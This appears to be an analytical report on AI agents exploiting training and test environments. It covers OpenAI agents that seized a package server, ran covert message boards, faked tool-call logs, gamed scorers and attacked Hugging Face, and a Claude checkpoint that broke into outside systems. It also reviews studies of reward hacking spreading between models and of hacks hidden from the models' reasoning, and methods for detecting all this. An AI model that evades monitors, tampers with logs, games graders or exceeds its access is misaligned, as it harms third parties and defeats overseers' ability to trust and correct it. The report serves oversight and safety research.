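After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks under different instructions and harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the harness and system prompt from its public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the lightweight prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. But the same model could be far more likely to attack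 infrastructure in one setup than in another, so a habit rewarded in training may hardly show in a product and return in a bare test environment.

### The Claude checkpoint that could not abort

OpenAI describes the July incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. A case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that serious harm does not require all three.

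In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a cybersecurity exercise, built by an outside partner, in which it had to retrieve a flag from a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model was unable to abort its task and went on to break into systems belonging to third parties.

The Claude checkpoint worked alone, with no message board or other agent to urge it on. OpenAI says that its own agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks, whereas the Claude checkpoint kept running after it had tried and failed to get out of its task. A model that is willing to stop can therefore still run for a long time if it has no way to exit. This does not explain why the checkpoint spent the extra time attacking outsiders, since it could have done nothing.

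Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth. Its preliminary view is that the case is no more severe than three others in which Claude models gained access to real systems during similar exercises. It says it trained the early checkpoint on a significantly different mix of environments from its later models, but does not say whether any of those environments rewarded similar behaviour. The case is therefore evidence about the conditions of an exploit, but not about its origin in training.

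Anthropic did look for the origin of the other three incidents. It was most concerned about biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but their rate did not increase over training, and it concluded that its environments probably did not reward the trait directly. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, because biased reasoning and out-of-bounds probing are different behaviours. But a finished model can have a bad habit even if its training logs show no increase in that behaviour.

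Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30 per cent. The rates differ widely on the same exercise, so the models' training matters as well as the broken task. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

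### Did the rewards cause the rise?

OpenAI says its graders sometimes rewarded exploits. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it is credible because OpenAI had both the transcripts and the rewards, and had little to gain by inventing a flaw in its own training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* fairly summarises the finding as training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

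It is harder to establish that these rewards made probing more common. The rate rose as training continued, and a policy-gradient update gives a good reason to expect that. But several other things were changing as well, and each could have raised the curve:

- The models were presumably becoming more capable, and a more capable agent can find more places to look.
- OpenAI trained IM1 to be persistent. If its rollouts grew longer, they would have contained more probing even at a constant rate per step.
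- From May, agents in training could read one another's notes on the package server, and some had found a way to the internet. Later rollouts had information and access that earlier ones lacked.
- Broken tasks may have been more frequent in some parts of the run than in others.
- The models may have begun to describe their probing more openly, as EleutherAI's fine-tuned model did with its exploits. A search that relies on reasoning text would then catch more cases without any change in behaviour. OpenAI also examined actions and outputs, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

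OpenAI examined these runs because they had led to a model that attacked another company, and it plots probing for only part of one of them. It has published no comparable plot for a run whose model behaved well. If probing rises just as steeply in such a run, the rise in IM1's training would do little to explain why IM1 in particular caused so much trouble.

OpenAI's technical report says that rewarding this kind of probing can reinforce it, and its blog post says that reinforcement "may have contributed" to IM1's tendency to use similar techniques in its cybersecurity tests. Neither document describes repeating part of the training with the rewarded exploits removed to see whether the probing still increases, which is the experiment that would do the most to settle the matter.

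### What outsiders could check

Much of the press coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), focused on the alerts that OpenAI had missed. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) looked more closely at what the company had left out. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Its technical report contains no code and uses a hypothetical example to show how agents passed messages to one another. Forlini found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's account of the attack, which includes code and evidence from the affected systems.

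The last complaint applies less to the blog post, which quotes real messages and short pieces of reasoning. Readers need the missing prompt to judge whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap by reporting that the instructions clearly restricted agents to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They also report that the agents discussed this restriction at length.

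OpenAI discloses less about the training cases. It gives no full transcript, no description of the graders, no date and no count of similar rollouts. It quotes the time requirement from the posting task, but not the rest of the instructions. Readers cannot tell whether either agent had been told to stay within certain limits, which affects how serious the behaviour was and how a developer should correct it.

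The outside investigation covered July in much more detail. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts with their reasoning intact, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They confirm that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found, more precisely, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

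Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI reports the same mistaken belief in its blog post and adds that none of the agents' later work improved their scores.

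This motive fits the idea that training had taught the models to satisfy graders. The agents could have stopped once they had the answer, but they kept working for days to make it acceptable to a check that did not exist. However, they had read in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and some had also read the public ExploitGym paper. A model could conclude from those two sources that it needed to fool a scorer, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

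The two accounts conflict over tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked, although every example they saw was a small test. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI means a different set of logs, and it is unclear from either document whether it does.

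The outside investigation has its own weaknesses. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

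The investigators' report adds almost nothing about training, because they and OpenAI had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wants for outside experts in serious cases, including running the models involved and analysing their training data. The investigators could not run IM1 because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the company removed from their report some of the context on how it had trained the model.

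## Why the behaviour returns after a loophole is closed

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI brought a rebuilt package server online because agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken over the old one. Engineers had blocked the paths the agents had exploited and removed the login they shared. The new server also started with an empty cache, which erased the agents' message board. Less than 63 hours later, an agent was creating directories on the rebuilt server. By the early hours of 9 July, more than 50 agents were using directory names to send one another messages.

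A behaviour can survive a repair in four ways:

- Training may have stored the habit in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that each update adjusts. The model then tends to look for similar shortcuts wherever it works.
- Earlier agents may have left files, accounts or credentials that later agents find.
- Agents may pass methods to each other, so that a single success spreads to many rollouts.
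- The obstacle that prompted the exploit may still be there, and a capable agent may think of the same way around it afresh.

Each of these routes predicts something different in the transcripts, and each suggests an experiment that could identify it.

| Route | What transcripts should show | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Habit in the weights | The behaviour appears on a clean server, sometimes even when honest work would succeed | Compare with a model trained the same way but without the rewarded exploit, which should show less of it |
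| Leftover material | The agent reads an old file or uses an old credential before it acts | Wipe the storage and revoke the credentials, which should end the behaviour |
| Methods passed between agents | Use of a method jumps soon after an agent shares it | Isolate the agents, which should leave only the inventors using it |
| Fresh invention | The reasoning leads from the obstacle to the idea with no outside hint | Repair the task, which should remove the behaviour, and try a model with no history of such rewards, which should still show it on the broken task |

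When an exploit returns, a trained habit and a new invention are the hardest causes to tell apart. Reinforcement makes a line of thought more likely but leaves the model no record of the reward, so an agent acting on habit may reason as if it had just thought of the idea. Reviewers can tell which it was only by comparing models.

### What the rebuild left open

Agents had been writing to the old server for months. OpenAI dates the first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file there to 20 April, three weeks before the note that asked for a missing protein file. The day after that note, other agents began to find such messages and add their own. They didn't need a security flaw because their shared login allowed writing. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. A month later, they were sharing the exact form of the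 requests that worked, and one agent obtained administrator rights.

The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, which led responders to discover the takeover. The responders' repairs blocked some of the known methods. At midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but about 35 hours later an agent reached a public bug-tracking site.

The repairs were not aimed at the message board. Responders had noticed it on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, its significance was not apparent to the leaders of incident response when the server was rebuilt. The rebuild erased the board's messages, but agents could still easily start a new one. Wijk and colleagues explain that the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it create directories, and that the server software isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart.

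### Where the new board came from

Old notes are an unlikely source of the renewed behaviour. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch to a new server had erased everything on the earlier board. The new board also worked differently. In May the agents had written notes into files, whereas in July they put the message in a directory name. Some material could have survived the wipe, because in May agents had also created repositories and relay programs on Hugging Face, outside OpenAI's control. But Wijk and colleagues report nothing to suggest that the founding agent had read any of it.

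That agent, identified as PHASEONE10841, had to exploit a bug whose output the target program discarded. While searching the package server for code or other useful information, it discovered that it could create directories and made several as tests. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that many other agents were using the same server. It then reasoned that it "could communicate via cache names" and that others might be working on related tasks. In its first message, it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

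The two official timelines differ slightly. OpenAI puts the first confirmed message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the founder's first message at about 23:00. Seven hours before the later time is about 16:00, so OpenAI's entry may record the founder's first test directory.

About five hours before PHASEONE10841 started the larger board, other agents had started a smaller one by requesting discussion pages with made-up names, which the server then stored. PHASEONE10841 did not know about the smaller board, so at least two groups of agents arrived at the same idea separately, on a server that had been empty two days before.

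The improvised board may not have been a new invention, because the agents were mostly copies of one model, IM1, and shared whatever habits its training had produced. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up various improvised boards since at least May, which suggests a stable trait. But Wijk and colleagues also report that agents from other companies have done the same in other incidents, so a model does not need OpenAI's training history to come up with the idea.

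Starting a board also seems to have been much rarer than joining one. The investigators identify two boards that began on 8 July, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which joined the main board. The number of founders is a lower bound on how many agents would have started a board, because an agent that finds one has no reason to start another. When so many agents run at once, even a small chance that each will start a board is enough to produce one. If one agent in 10,000 would do so unprompted, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does is 86 per cent.

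Reviewers can sometimes tell directly from transcripts whether an agent invented a behaviour or copied it. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a directory as its personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent reasoned that the main message list was too crowded and set up its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Later that day, a third agent inspected another agent's mailbox and copied the pattern, which it called a new convention in its reasoning. A search for the word "mailbox" would have grouped all three together, although the first two agents invented the device and the third copied it.

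### Whether earlier exposure made a difference

OpenAI notes that the agents behind the July board came from a model trained while the first board and its internet access existed. It says that reinforcing improvised channels during training "likely made the idea" of using the package server as a message board more obvious.

Wijk and colleagues found no evidence to confirm or refute this, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope of their work. They did not compare exposed and unexposed models. One researcher suggested to them that training in collaboration might explain why the agents obeyed requests from strangers on the board, but this was also out of scope.

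Exposure to an existing board cannot explain the first one, because the agent that left the note on 12 May had no board to learn from. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training with its official collaboration tool, and describes how improvised channels could arise without any plan. An agent might write a note into shared storage as a memory aid, or to test the system. Another agent finds the note, infers that other agents are present, and replies. If the reply helps and the rollout earns a reward, the training update reinforces the exchange.

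Exposure could still have made later agents quicker to start a board, or more likely to join one. The clearest test would train two versions of IM1 in the same way, except that one would have access to the May board and the other would train on a server that kept agents apart. Both would then get the same impossible tasks on identical clean servers. Comparing a checkpoint from before 12 May with a later one would be easier but less informative, because the later checkpoint would also be more capable and more persistent.

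GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, but without the number of Sol agents launched, there is no participation rate to compare. OpenAI also has not said whether Sol's training overlapped with the first board. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes, which is still unknown for the July board.

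### A flat rate with a serious rise inside it

OpenAI measured unauthorised communication during one of IM1's training runs and found that serious cases rose sharply while the overall rate stayed flat. This helps explain how a habit can grow without attracting notice. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an expanded scale, which indicates that they remained a small part of the total.

Suppose that throughout training 1,000 of every 100,000 rollouts contain some unauthorised communication, but the serious cases among them rise from 10 to 100. A reviewer who tracks only the total would see a constant rate of 1 per cent and miss the tenfold increase in serious cases.

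One would expect this pattern if reward had reinforced only some of the behaviour. A note that gets no reply doesn't help the rollout that produced it, whereas a shared file or answer can turn a failure into a pass. Training could therefore favour exchanges of useful data while leaving note-writing about as common as before.

Material that earlier agents left on a shared server could produce the same curves. If it accumulated during the run, later agents would have had more to exchange even if their inclinations had not changed. OpenAI gives no dates for the run, so it is unclear how much of it took place while the May board was active. Running early and late checkpoints on empty servers would distinguish between the two explanations.

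### What later agents inherited

The clearest case of leftover material came at the end of the incident. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its administrator passes. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the encrypted key in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging passes. They decrypted the key, forged a new pass and regained administrator access.

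These later agents ran on a different internal model. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but that its later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different. It could not have relied on IM1's particular habits, and it did not need to rediscover the flaw through which the key had been stolen, because the files supplied the method. Their presence does not explain why the model chose to use them, since an agent could also have found the key and ignored it.

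The case also shows that deleting accounts may not be enough to remove agents' access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but an agent that still held a working signing key could have created new ones at any time, without keeping a program running on the server. Some leftover credentials also last a long time, such as the access tokens that agents obtained on 9 July, which were valid for a year.

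Leftover material can take effect even if no other agent chooses to use it. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the server's cache with one of their own, to try to get the machine they had been told to attack to load it. Any later workload that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything had loaded the replacement image.

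Conventions also outlasted the agents that invented them. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, several agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues count 429 signed messages by the end of that day. They later saw a new set of agents rediscover the board and adopt the first set's signing scheme. Separate agents are unlikely to reinvent a particular signing format, unlike the general idea of leaving a message, so its reuse is good evidence that the later agents inherited it.

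### How one success reached other agents

While the agents were running, a method could spread within hours. The best-documented example is faking the output of tool calls in their own transcripts. At least three agents seem to have managed this on or before 9 July without others adopting their techniques. A fourth agent then posted a ready-to-use code package on the board, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had successfully altered some output. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the packaging made the difference, but they warn that their reconstructed times may be wrong. One of the earlier inventors had no chance to share its technique, since its run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own machine.

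The attack on Hugging Face spread in a similar way. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the technique and posted it, participation rose to more than 90 per cent.

A message board also lets a project continue after the rollout that started it ends. PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget when an agent with the same task and a far larger budget appeared. PHASEONE10841 gave the new agent a file of its findings, which the new agent used to skip work that was already done. The new agent later revived the idea of a script that would send information about the scorer to the board after an agent had submitted its answer. Interest in that idea had largely faded on the morning of 9 July. If such records remain after a loophole is closed, they give the next agent a head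 start on the alternatives.

The board's history cannot show how much the messages contributed to this, because the same model wrote and read nearly all of them and every agent faced nearly the same obstacle. A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the messages from the effects of the shared model and the similar obstacles.

### An experiment on transmission

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a September 2026 paper from Meta and Duke University, reports an experiment on four small open models. The researchers first gave the models synthetic documents about how coding tests run, then trained them with GRPO on 1,461 difficult programming problems. They deliberately used a weak grader that loaded and ran whatever files the model submitted. All four models learned to exploit it, although their instructions during training did not mention reward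 hacking.

Two of the trained models served as sources of example code. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly submitted an extra configuration file that changed the test report. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the test program before it could record a failure. The researchers showed each of 14 target models 3, 5 or 10 passing submissions from one source as reference code and asked the target to solve a different problem. The targets had not gone through this training, and the experiment did not change their weights.

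A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. This excluded programs that contained an exploit but would have passed anyway. The researchers inspected 400 positive cases by hand, and all were real hacks.

In a second set-up, the Qwen source wrote only a plan in ordinary language and the target wrote the code. These are the results for seven of the targets:

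| Target | Hacks after 3 code examples | Hacks after 10 code examples | Hacks after a plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

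A small model's exploit could therefore spread to much stronger models. A model's strength did not determine whether it copied the exploit code, since GPT-5.5 almost never did and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did. Resistance to the exploit in code examples also did not predict resistance to it in plans. Llama 3.3 70B ignored the exploit in code examples but often implemented it when a plan told it to, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse.

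The form of the exploit mattered too. After 10 examples from the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 18.6 per cent of submissions, compared with 84.9 per cent for the Qwen source. The researchers suggest that a configuration file looks like ordinary, reusable test equipment, while a command that ends the program has no obvious connection with the problem.

Controls suggest that the sources' training was responsible. Sources trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost no hacking. When an untrained model wrote the plans, the targets hacked in at most 1 per cent of problems, even if they could revise their code repeatedly after test failures. In this environment, then, the targets rarely invented hacks themselves, and most of their hacking came from what they had been shown.

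GPT-5.5 became less resistant to hacking after a failed attempt. In another version of the experiment, a target whose first submission failed received the error messages and could try again. GPT-5.5 produced at least one confirmed hack in 14.5 per cent of these episodes after 3 examples from the Qwen source, and in 24.9 per cent after 10. These figures cover only problems where the first attempt failed, so they are not directly comparable with the table. They do show that a model can decline an exploit at first and use it after an honest attempt fails, which a test of first attempts would miss.

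### When the source is gone

Retiring the model that learned an exploit may not stop the exploit if other agents still see that model's code. The researchers tested this by arranging agents in chains. The first target saw code from the trained source, the next saw only the first target's code that passed the tests, and so on. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploit along the chain. On problems that the target could solve honestly no more than half the time, the exploit sometimes persisted, and the one that ended the test program early became more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

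A simple formula explains both outcomes. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions that one agent hands on. The next agent sees k of them. When x is small, the chance that one of those k is a hack is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ the probability that it solves a problem honestly after seeing none. The next agent then produces about kxθ₁ hacks per attempt and about u₀ honest passes, so the share of hacks is multiplied at each step by

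R = kθ₁ / u₀

R is the factor by which a small share of hacks is multiplied at each step. If R is below 1, the exploit dies out, and if it is above 1, the share grows. Suppose an agent sees five examples and, when exactly one is a hack, copies it one time in ten. If the agent solves 80 per cent of problems honestly, R is 0.625, and a 2 per cent share of hacks falls to about 1.3 per cent at the next step. If it solves only 25 per cent honestly, R is 2, and the share doubles to about 4 per cent.

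The formula has the same form as an epidemic model. It assumes that no agent invents the exploit by itself, so it fits the July board poorly, where agents invented it at least twice in one day. Its conclusion about difficulty still applies. Honest successes compete with an exploit for a place in shared code, much as they do for reinforcement during training, so an exploit spreads most easily in a codebase for problems that agents can seldom solve.

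In nine chains that the researchers examined, Gemini 3.1 Pro added comments justifying the exploit, and these became more frequent and more persuasive as the code passed along the chain. Code from the sixth step was then more likely to spread the exploit than the original code from Gemma. With 10 examples and a chance to respond to failures, Llama 3.3 70B never hacked after seeing the original code but hacked in 38.1 per cent of episodes after seeing the sixth-step code.

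A weak grader can also give more influence to a coder that exploits it. When coordinating models had to choose among four coders for each task, several chose the hacking coder more often than untrained versions of the same models did, because its record of passes looked good. The hacking coder would then handle more tasks, and the other coders would see more of its code.

The weak grader stays in place throughout the experiment, so the results show how an exploit spreads while it still works, but not how targets behave after the grader is fixed. The experiment also covers only Python problems and three exploits, each easy to describe in a few lines. OpenAI's agents exchanged far more elaborate methods, without anyone presenting the material to them as reference code.

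### From exploits to other misconduct

A habit in the weights may also return in a form that has little to do with the original loophole. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about reward hacks, through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it in real coding environments that were open to those hacks and that Anthropic had used for its own models.

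The model learned to hack. Without being trained to, it also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code. How the prompt described hacking made a large difference to these other behaviours, and a remedy called inoculation prompting is based on this finding.

In one study, a model given ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

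The experiment shows that exploits in realistic training can have these consequences, but the researchers had taught the model about the hacks and chosen environments where the hacks worked. It does not show how often an exploit that a model discovers by chance in a large, varied training run would have them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of AISI, only partly reproduced the effect outside a company's production training. How far the effect depends on the model and the training set-up is therefore uncertain, so a reviewer who finds a rewarded exploit needs to test that particular model for wider misconduct.

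Concealment is a narrower side effect of telling models not to hack. In a separate part of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the researchers described the exploits in the prompt and varied the accompanying instruction, using wording from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Telling models not to hack delayed the behaviour and reduced it somewhat but did not prevent it. It also changed what some of them wrote in their reasoning.

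Qwen2.5-Coder-14B openly acknowledged 98 per cent of its hacks when the prompt asked for them, but 0.7 per cent when the prompt forbade hacking. In nearly all the other cases where hacking was forbidden, its reasoning gave no hint of the exploit. The reward depended on passing the weak grader and formatting the reasoning correctly, so concealing a hack did not directly increase it.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B more often presented its exploit as legitimate, doing so in 61.2 per cent of cases under a prompt stating that only dangerously misaligned systems would hack. It still identified the exploits correctly when asked factual questions, but when asked about its own use of them, it was more likely to claim that they prevented reward hacking.

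Gemma-3-12B reacted differently, acknowledging nearly 90 per cent of its hacks under the same prompt. If a developer adds a ban after discovering an exploit, it may therefore make hacks much harder to find in one model's reasoning but leave them visible in another's.

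## Searching stored transcripts for exploits nobody noticed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs, out of 141,006 stored, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It identified all three incidents, the earliest from April, within a day of starting. Anthropic hadn't known about them, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

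A retrospective review searches stored transcripts and system logs for exploits that nobody noticed at the time. Recall is the share of exploits that the review finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real exploits. Both are hard to keep high in a large archive, where exploits may be very rare and even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

The work has seven steps:

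1. List every system that holds records, and check the list for gaps.
2. Define the behaviour and a scale of severity.
3. Run a cheap filter over everything.
4. Have a model read the transcripts that the filter flags.
5. Have people check a random sample of the model's findings.
6. Have people read a random sample of the transcripts that nothing flagged.
7. Revise the definition and the filter in light of the findings, and search again.

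### A complete list of records

For its July scan, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which a model uses search tools to decide where to look, because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, the one with the Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint that could not abort its task. It had happened in January, before the other three. Reading the 141,006 scanned runs more carefully would not have revealed it, because it was not among them.

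Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at OpenAI. After their first visit, they asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and after their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. At both companies, preparing data for outsiders helped expose the gaps. A reviewer can also look for gaps by comparing counts. The trainer receives a reward for each training rollout it uses, so the number of logged rewards should roughly match the number of stored transcripts. For tests, the reviewer can compare the number of transcripts with the number of runs launched.

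Reviewers should also search shared servers. OpenAI reports one two-way exchange between agents on a second package server on 17 June, which a search of only one server could have missed. OpenAI also preserved the storage of the server that agents had taken over before building a replacement. Wiping the machine would have destroyed evidence along with the message board.

A review of rewarded exploits needs at least these records:

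| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | What the model noticed and why it took a step | It can be incomplete or misleading |
| Tool calls and outputs | Which commands the agent ran and what came back | Agents can sometimes falsify them |
| Network and server logs | Which machines the agent contacted, and when | They may not identify the rollout |
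| Grader output and reward | Which checks passed and how much reward followed | They rarely reveal how the agent passed |
| Prompt, task files and grader code | What the task allowed and whether it was solvable | Developers may have changed them since |

A transcript doesn't prove what an agent did. The agents that falsified tool calls in July ran a different command from the one shown in the transcript. To detect this, a reviewer needs a record the agent could not alter, such as a network log kept on another machine.

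All of these records should carry the same rollout identifier, along with the checkpoint that produced the rollout. Without a shared identifier, reviewers have to match the records by time, which is difficult when thousands of agents run at once. Reviewers also need the checkpoint and the reward to find out whether training reinforced the behaviour.

### Deciding what counts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from non-cyber evaluations, reinforcement learning environments and subagents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

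This result is reassuring about break-ins, but it is weak evidence about rewarded exploits in general, because most of them need no internet access. An agent that rewrites its tests or copies an answer from the grader's folder may never contact a public address. The same filter might have missed the OpenAI agent that copied a hidden software library.

A definition has to be precise enough for different readers to apply it the same way. For example, Anthropic's classifier for biased reasoning in training flags an episode if the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Across five models and three stages of training, it flagged between 1.7 and 4.1 per cent of episodes.

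In 42.1 per cent of the episodes Anthropic flagged from Claude Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests would not check something. In 12.7 per cent, it found a loophole in the rules. In another 18.6 per cent, it made excuses for giving up, which is a fault but not an exploit. The definition of a flagged episode also excludes cases where an agent breaks a rule without mentioning it. A reviewer who wants to count exploits should therefore define them by what the agent did and what the task allowed, and use the reasoning as supporting evidence.

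Severity needs its own definition, since OpenAI's count of unauthorised messages stayed flat while the serious ones multiplied. A workable scale for agents could have five levels:

| Level | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found an answer with ordinary tools | Copied a fix from a project's version history |
| 2 | Interfered with the grader | Rewrote a test so that it always passes |
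| 3 | Used a flaw or excess permission inside the environment | Gave itself administrator rights to change a file |
| 4 | Misused shared infrastructure | Traded answers with other agents through a package server |
| 5 | Entered or damaged someone else's systems | Broke into a company unconnected with the task |

Reviewers should record separately whether an exploit attempt worked and whether it earned reward. A failed break-in may be more alarming than a successful look at the version history, but the second may have shaped the model more.

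The classifier that Wijk and colleagues used on the message board was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer directly from attempts to tamper with logs. They therefore merged the two categories, which lost some detail but avoided reporting misleading separate counts.

### A cheap filter over everything

Before the July incidents, Anthropic checked most of its evaluations only by running an automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10 per cent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six break-ins, and only a 10 per cent chance of including the single run by Mythos 5. A simple filter costs so little per transcript that it can cover the whole archive.

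To find exploits inside an environment, reviewers can filter transcripts for changes to test files, access to the grader's folders, or a submission identical to the reference solution. They can also filter for suspicious passes, such as one on a task that no other model has solved, or one in far fewer steps than the task normally takes. Text addressed to a grader is another clue. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks whose prompts never mentioned one. Searching for that word in tasks without a reviewer would be easy to run and would return fairly few false positives.

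The early stages of a search for exploits should let through any doubtful transcript, because nobody may ever look again at one that is wrongly discarded. A filter for training data can be stricter, since wrongly discarding a good example loses only one among many. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a training-data filter with four stages. Simple rules remove malformed tool calls, a language model judges whether the solution addresses the problem, a sandbox runs it, and experts inspect a sample of what remains, concentrating on borderline and risky cases.

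The losses also compound from stage to stage. If a filter lets through 80 per cent of real exploits, the model that reads them catches 90 per cent of those, and people correctly confirm 95 per cent of what the model caught, the whole search finds 68 per cent.

The four incidents that Anthropic found again are a weak test of its search. Anthropic already knew about them when it broadened the search, so they weren't a random sample of all serious incidents. Even if they had been, finding all four would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the search catches at least 47 per cent of such incidents. A better test is to add transcripts containing artificial exploits, written by someone who has not seen the filter. If the search finds 80 out of 100, its recall for that kind of exploit is roughly 80 per cent.

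### Reading millions of transcripts

A model can read far more transcripts than people can, but it makes mistakes on a large scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 4,000 of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts contained a real exploit. The reading model catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other transcripts. It then flags 3,600 real cases and about 92,000 false ones:

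precision = 3,600 / (3,600 + 91,960) ≈ 3.8 per cent

People would have to read about 27 flagged transcripts for each real exploit they found. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the full set would take one full-time reviewer about 15,900 hours, or nearly nine years.

Catching all 4,000 exploits would raise precision to only 4.2 per cent, while cutting the false flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 28 per cent. A second model could cut them by rereading whatever the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 3,240 real cases and about 920 false ones, for a precision of 78 per cent. In practice, two models that read the same misleading explanation may well make the same mistake.

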